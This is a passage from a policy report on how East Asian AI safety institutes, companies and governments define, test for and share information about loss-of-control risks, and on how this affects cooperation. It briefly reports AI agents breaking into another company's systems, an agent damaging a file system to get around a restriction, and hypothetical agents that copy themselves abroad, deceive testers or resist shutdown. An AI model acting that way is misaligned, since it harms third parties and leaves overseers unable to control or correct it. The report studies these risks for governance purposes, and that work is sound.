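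*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA, by contrast, as a coalition whose main function is to represent China in international discussions of AI and, to a lesser degree, to advise the government. It launched at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number it uses, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Forming a coalition spared the government from choosing among institutions that had been competing for the role.

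The Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety and calls the body a research network.

Its leading figures are far more outspoken about extreme risks than Kim or Murakami. Andrew Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people were creating a much more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan co-wrote an article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of human control. Singer and colleagues think these experts are sincere, but that the government backs the association mostly to have a part in global discussions.

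As of June 2025 the association tested no models itself and did not seem designed to, but several of its members do. Their tests range from checking for output that the government considers damaging to China's image to checking whether a model would help somebody make dangerous chemicals. Shanghai AI Lab's risk reports are the most extensive of this work. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the members' testing is sometimes unclear.

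The coalition has no single risk list, though. Its restated commitments, launched in July 2025, no longer mentioned "uncontrollable elements", but one of its members, Shanghai AI Lab, published red lines for self-replication at the same conference.

### Institutes and companies compared

| Sign of loss of control | Korea's institute | Japan's institute | Shanghai AI Lab, for China |
|---|---|---|---|
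| Resisting shutdown | Not named, but evasion of oversight is | Not named; companies check that people can stop an agent | No separate area |
| Deceiving testers | Manipulation and deception | False answers, feigned obedience | Strategic deception |
| Copying itself | Named | Named | Named |
| Gaining access | Bypassing safety mechanisms | Taking over permissions | Mainly as skill at cyberattacks |
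| Who tests | The institute | Mainly the companies | The laboratory |
| Named results on these signs | None found | None found | Published |

The Korean institute's list includes a risk that Naver removed from its framework in July 2026 and that KT's list of AI-native risks never included. This gives some support to the state view, since a public body has taken up a risk that companies leave out. But the institute has not published results, so outsiders can't tell whether it tests Naver's models for deception. They also can't tell whether Naver ever carried out its quarterly assessments.

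Japan's companies could be quicker to follow, because several take their risk categories from government guidance and an official text now names self-replication. Until they use that text, the institute lists the risk, but testing for it is left to companies whose 2025 reports didn't mention it. In China, a state-backed laboratory tests for several of the behaviours that the industry's commitments leave out.

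The institutes do not test for resistance to shutdown, which is odd because TC260 describes it plainly and it is among the easier signs of loss of control to test. Ordering agents to stop halfway through their tasks requires no early access to models, so an institute could start immediately with any model whose weights are public.

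## How differing risk lists affect cooperation on frontier AI

An institute can test on its own how often an agent fails to stop when ordered. But an agent that escapes from a company in Seoul could be running on servers in Osaka an hour later, so countries also need to warn each other and compare findings. Companies that leave loss of control out of their codes probably make this cooperation harder, mainly in reporting incidents. So far, though, governments and experts have largely agreed on what the risk is without the codes, and politics explains more of the weak cooperation between the United States and China than the codes do.

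### How a missing category could get in the way

Suppose a Korean company's AI agent copies itself to rented servers in Japan, and the company's staff can't find all the copies. Before Japanese officials can do anything useful, four things have to go right:

- **A shared definition.** Somebody at the company has to recognise the event as more than a software fault, and officials in Japan have to understand the term in the same way.
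- **A comparable test.** If testers in both countries have measured how readily such agents copy themselves, Japan can judge how far the copies might spread.
- **A trigger for reporting.** Some rule has to tell the company which incidents to report, to whom and how quickly.
- **A counterpart.** Japanese officials need a person inside the company who knows the system and is allowed to talk to them.

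If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would work only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In practice the steps probably succeed or fail together. A company that has thought about loss of control is likely to have a definition, a test, a reporting rule and a responsible person, while one that has never considered it may have none of them. Leaving loss of control off a risk list could therefore matter a good deal.

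If a company's AI code omits loss of control, others can fill much of the gap. Ministers can agree on a definition, institutes can run tests, and a law can set the trigger for action. The omission harms cooperation only where nobody else has filled the gap. The hardest part to supply from outside is a counterpart at the company for others to work with.

### Governments already had a definition

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a model could do this by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating or adapting without explicit human approval. The word "propensity" is useful because it covers what a model tends to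 do as well as what it can do.

Korea, Japan and Singapore signed the ministerial statement of 22 May 2024, a day after Naver and Samsung signed the Seoul commitments, but China did not. The ministers affirmed that developers have a "particular responsibility" for the safety of frontier AI systems. A Korean or Japanese company that wanted to add loss of control to its code could have copied the wording from the statement its own government signed. Korea's AI Safety Institute names almost the same behaviours as the statement.

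The statement is at Level 2 on the reading scale, because the ministers named the risk but set no test or limit for it. They planned to work with companies and others to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025. The British hosts put this plan near the top of their press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

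The thresholds don't seem to have followed. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report on global AI governance, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) write that the Paris summit and the 2026 summit in India played down safety in favour of development, innovation and investment. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* still listed clear, usable red lines for behaviour that undermines control as a problem for researchers to work out.

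The Singapore document is better evidence of agreement between China and other countries. It came out of a meeting there on 18 and 19 May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk, which it treats as a research priority. Its definition of loss of control is close to this report's. Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen sat on the steering committee. The contributors included staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, two people from CAICT, Kim Myung-joo and a colleague from the Korean institute, and Yuma Kurihara from the Japanese one.

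They all took part as individuals, so a Huawei employee's contribution doesn't commit Huawei. Still, Chinese and foreign experts seem to share enough of an idea of the risk to work together. Yao Xu and colleagues, who are sharply critical of American policy, also want countries to define "intolerable" risks together, and the first they list is the systemic loss of control of highly autonomous systems.

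### A shared definition has not produced a shared test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science runs the best-developed joint testing. Formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is a group of these institutes and similar government offices. In its exercises, several members test the same models and compare results. The third exercise focused on agents, and the network published the results in July 2025.

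In the third joint testing exercise, Singapore's institute led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain's led tests of cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the agents in the cybersecurity strand. Because hardly anyone had much experience of testing agents, the main result was a better understanding of how to test them. The participants did not set out to rank models.

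The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission. China and the United States, which build the most capable models, did not take part. All the participants were public bodies, not companies.

All nine had backed the Seoul statement 14 months earlier, and so had agreed that evading human oversight was a severe risk. They then chose to test for leaks, fraud and hacking. Hacking skill is relevant to loss of control because an agent would need it to break out of a well-defended system, but nobody tested whether the agents would try to escape.

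Company codes can't be the direct reason, because no company had a say. More likely, the risks were chosen because they are easier to score. A tester can check whether an agent sent a customer's address to a stranger, but when a model scores low on a dangerous task, the tester has to work out whether it failed or only pretended to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes loss-of-control assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

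The Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026) reports that 30 researchers and engineers from the two institutes took part. On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese side presented its work on health care, robotics, data and conformity assessment (checking products against a standard). On the second day, the two sides discussed how to test models in different languages and cultures, and the Korean side described red-teaming for models that handle images or sound as well as text.

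The Japanese side also presented JAI-Trust, a project to build safety benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. It has eight working groups, on bias, harmful conversations, disinformation, risks in particular fields, jailbreaking, data leaks, agents and security. Loss of control has no group of its own, though it could come up in the group on agents.

The institutes signed nothing and announced no joint plan. That is a pity, because both already list deception and self-copying as risks. They could give the same agents the same tasks in Korean and Japanese and compare how often the agents exceed their permissions. This would require no new agreement on definitions and no access to unreleased models.

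Foreign testers don't need a company's permission either if its model has public weights. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, although Moonshot had signed neither set of commitments. For many Chinese models, a gap in the developer's risk list therefore does little to prevent comparable tests. The gap matters more for closed models and for what happens inside a company before release.

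### Which incidents would set off a warning

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they haven't said publicly which ones. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington within days, and at the end of it the two governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November.

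The US and Chinese official texts even use different names for the incidents. The White House refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council to "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The difference is probably harmless, though it could confuse anyone who reserves "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people.

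The missing threshold is a bigger problem. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. But *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

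The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would presumably count as serious, since the agents broke into another company's systems. The DeepSeek agent that damaged a file system while trying to get around a restriction would presumably not, because the harm stayed inside DeepSeek. A warning could help most with cases between these two, such as an agent that copies itself to a foreign server and leaves no visible damage for a week. Neither government has said whether it would report such a case.

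A government can only pass on what it knows, so the companies' documents matter. Neither side has announced a role for companies in the channel. The Chinese commitments require an emergency response plan, but they don't require anyone to notify a foreign government or to treat an escaped agent differently from a physical fault in a data centre. Naming the risk doesn't by itself create a duty to report it, since even OpenAI, with its detailed framework, has no written duty to report serious incidents to outsiders. A company that hasn't named the risk is still worse placed, because its engineers have less reason to recognise that outsiders should hear about such an event.

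The channel could also fail after everyone has done their part. Thorbecke recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. Both sides knew the object was a balloon, so the call did not fail over a difference in definitions.

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. China, Japan, South Korea and the United States are all G20 members. Companies would have to supply much of the disclosed information, and a company with no category for loss of control might honestly report no such incidents. A common reporting form with a question about agents that ignored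 an order to stop would largely solve this.

Agreeing on such a form could be difficult. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the United States and China to address its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). APEC members did find some common ground that week, focusing on safe deployment and responsible use, according to Stan's *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* (2026). The companies' ethics codes use much the same language, and it is probably easy for APEC members to agree on for the same reason.

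### Where companies take part

Most of this cooperation involves governments, institutes or individual experts. Only one of the eight initiatives in the table includes companies themselves, and all three of those companies are American.

| Initiative | Participants from East Asia | Role of companies | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Korea, Japan | None as signatories | Named as evading human oversight |
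| Third joint test, July 2025 | Korea, Japan | None | Not tested |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed July 2025 | China | None announced | Not in its stated goals |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Experts from China, Korea and Japan | Staff of four large Chinese companies, as individuals | A research priority |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | China | None announced | Incidents not defined |
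| Joint standards body (SAFA), planned September 2026 | None reported | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not established |
| Korea–Japan workshop, October 2026 | Korea, Japan | None | Not established |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | China, Japan and Korea belong to the G20 | None announced | Human oversight among its topics |

China's World AI Cooperation Organization is the least concerned with dangerous models. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) gives its goals as cooperation on innovation, narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and coordinated governance. A year later, Yao Xu and colleagues still described it as a Chinese proposal, mainly for a platform for the Global South. A country could join to get cheaper models and training for its engineers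 without anyone asking what its companies do about agents that resist shutdown. Different risk lists would hardly hinder that kind of cooperation, but such cooperation also wouldn't do much about loss of control.

The body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is the opposite case, because the companies themselves are the members. ZDNet Korea reports that the body, provisionally called SAFA, could start work at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is expected to cover frontier AI testing and the response to safety incidents, and the three companies are discussing common standards that go beyond each firm's own assessments. They could end up writing the definition, the test and the trigger described above, with their own staff as the counterparts.

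This gives the Korean worry about exclusion some basis. If customers and regulators come to expect the three companies' tests, Korean developers will have to pass tests they had no part in designing. Korea also has few people who could argue about the details. It has only six safety evaluation staff, according to a ZDNet Korea headline from the previous day.

Naming loss of control in its code would give Naver something to offer such a body, for example results showing whether agents obey an order to stop as reliably in Korean as in English. It wouldn't get Naver in, since the members are there because of their models. In July 2026, two months before the plan for SAFA became public, Naver dropped both the loss-of-control category and its promise to work with the Frontier Model Forum from its framework.

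The list of contributors to the Singapore Consensus also suggests that risk lists don't determine who takes part. It includes staff from four large Chinese companies, although the Chinese industry's joint commitments barely touch on loss of control. No Korean or Japanese company is represented, even though both governments had named the risk in Seoul. The Chinese companies may have taken part because their models are strong, or because Concordia AI, which helped to organise the work, has good contacts with Chinese developers. Korean companies aren't shut out of such discussions in general, since Naver and LG AI Research reviewed Bengio and colleagues' report.

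### Geopolitics, export controls and secrecy

Yao Xu and colleagues blame rivalry between the major powers for the fragmentation of AI governance. They argue that the United States and China each develop risk categories and tests at home, then try to get other countries to adopt them. The resulting standards are incompatible, smaller countries come under pressure to choose a side, and cross-border cooperation becomes more expensive. They cite a forecast by the research firm IDC that by 2028 differing national laws will force about 70% of multinational companies to run separate AI systems in different jurisdictions.

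The risk lists may differ partly because cooperation is weak, and the differences may also weaken cooperation. A Chinese developer that never exchanges test results with foreign companies has less reason to use their risk categories, and using different categories makes exchanges harder.

Export controls are a more specific complaint. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that major disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after Trump and Xi met in November. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said new American curbs on AI chips could strain the relationship further. A Chinese official may well see little point in describing a model's weaknesses to a government that is trying to slow its development. But the two governments agreed on the incident channel while controls were in place,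 so the controls don't rule out all cooperation.

Companies everywhere have reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on how an agent escaped may reveal how a company trains its models and will certainly embarrass it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* suggests that companies start by sharing safety information that gives competitors little advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do. It also suggests test facilities where evaluators can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the test questions. These arrangements would ease concerns about secrecy, but they wouldn't help with a company that doesn't test for loss of control.

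DeepSeek's paper on its misbehaving agents is probably the most useful disclosure about loss of control by any East Asian company so far. DeepSeek had no known code that named the risk, and it published the paper during a quarrel with Washington. Neither stopped its engineers from sharing what they had seen, but DeepSeek had no obligation to publish, and the next company may not.

Geopolitics seems to be the strongest explanation for why the United States and China cooperate so little. It explains much less about Korea and Japan. Both are American allies, signed the Seoul statement and have a safety institute, yet their institutes held no joint technical workshop until October 2026. Small staffs and the novelty of the subject seem more likely causes of that delay. The companies' silence may have contributed too, since it meant that no domestic developer was asking either institute for a common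 test.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Comparing countries won't settle this, because China differs from Korea in politics, chips and models as well as in its companies' codes. It would be better to compare companies in the same country before and after one of them changes its code. Suppose company A adds loss of control to its code, and the number of incidents it discloses to foreign institutes rises from one a year to five. Company B changes nothing, and its disclosures rise from one to four. The estimated effect of the code is then

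(5 − 1) − (4 − 1) = 1

and not four, because most of the increase happened at B as well and must have some other cause, such as better relations between governments.

This would still overstate the codes' effect if A changed its code because it was already keener to cooperate. A change imposed from outside would be more informative. For example, if Korea's science ministry required certain developers to list loss of control, researchers could compare companies the rule only just covers with those it only just excludes.

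Changes in export controls offer another way to test whether the codes affect cooperation. According to Yao Xu and colleagues, Washington has adjusted its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China several times. If Chinese companies share more when the rules loosen and less when they tighten, while their codes stay the same, the controls affect sharing more than the codes do. To check whether companies hold back to protect their training methods, an institute could offer them a test that reveals nothing about those methods, such as counting how often a model ignores orders to stop. If companies whose codes name loss of control accept and similar companies whose codes don't name it refuse, the codes probably matter. If they all refuse, they must have some reason besides protecting their methods.

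The most direct evidence would be a record of a real incident showing who noticed it, whom they told, how long each step took and where the warning stopped. If an engineer saw an agent copy itself and found nobody in the company responsible for dealing with it, the gap in the company's code would be a plausible cause. If the warning reached a ministry within hours and officials decided not to call the other side, adding a clause to the code would have made no difference.
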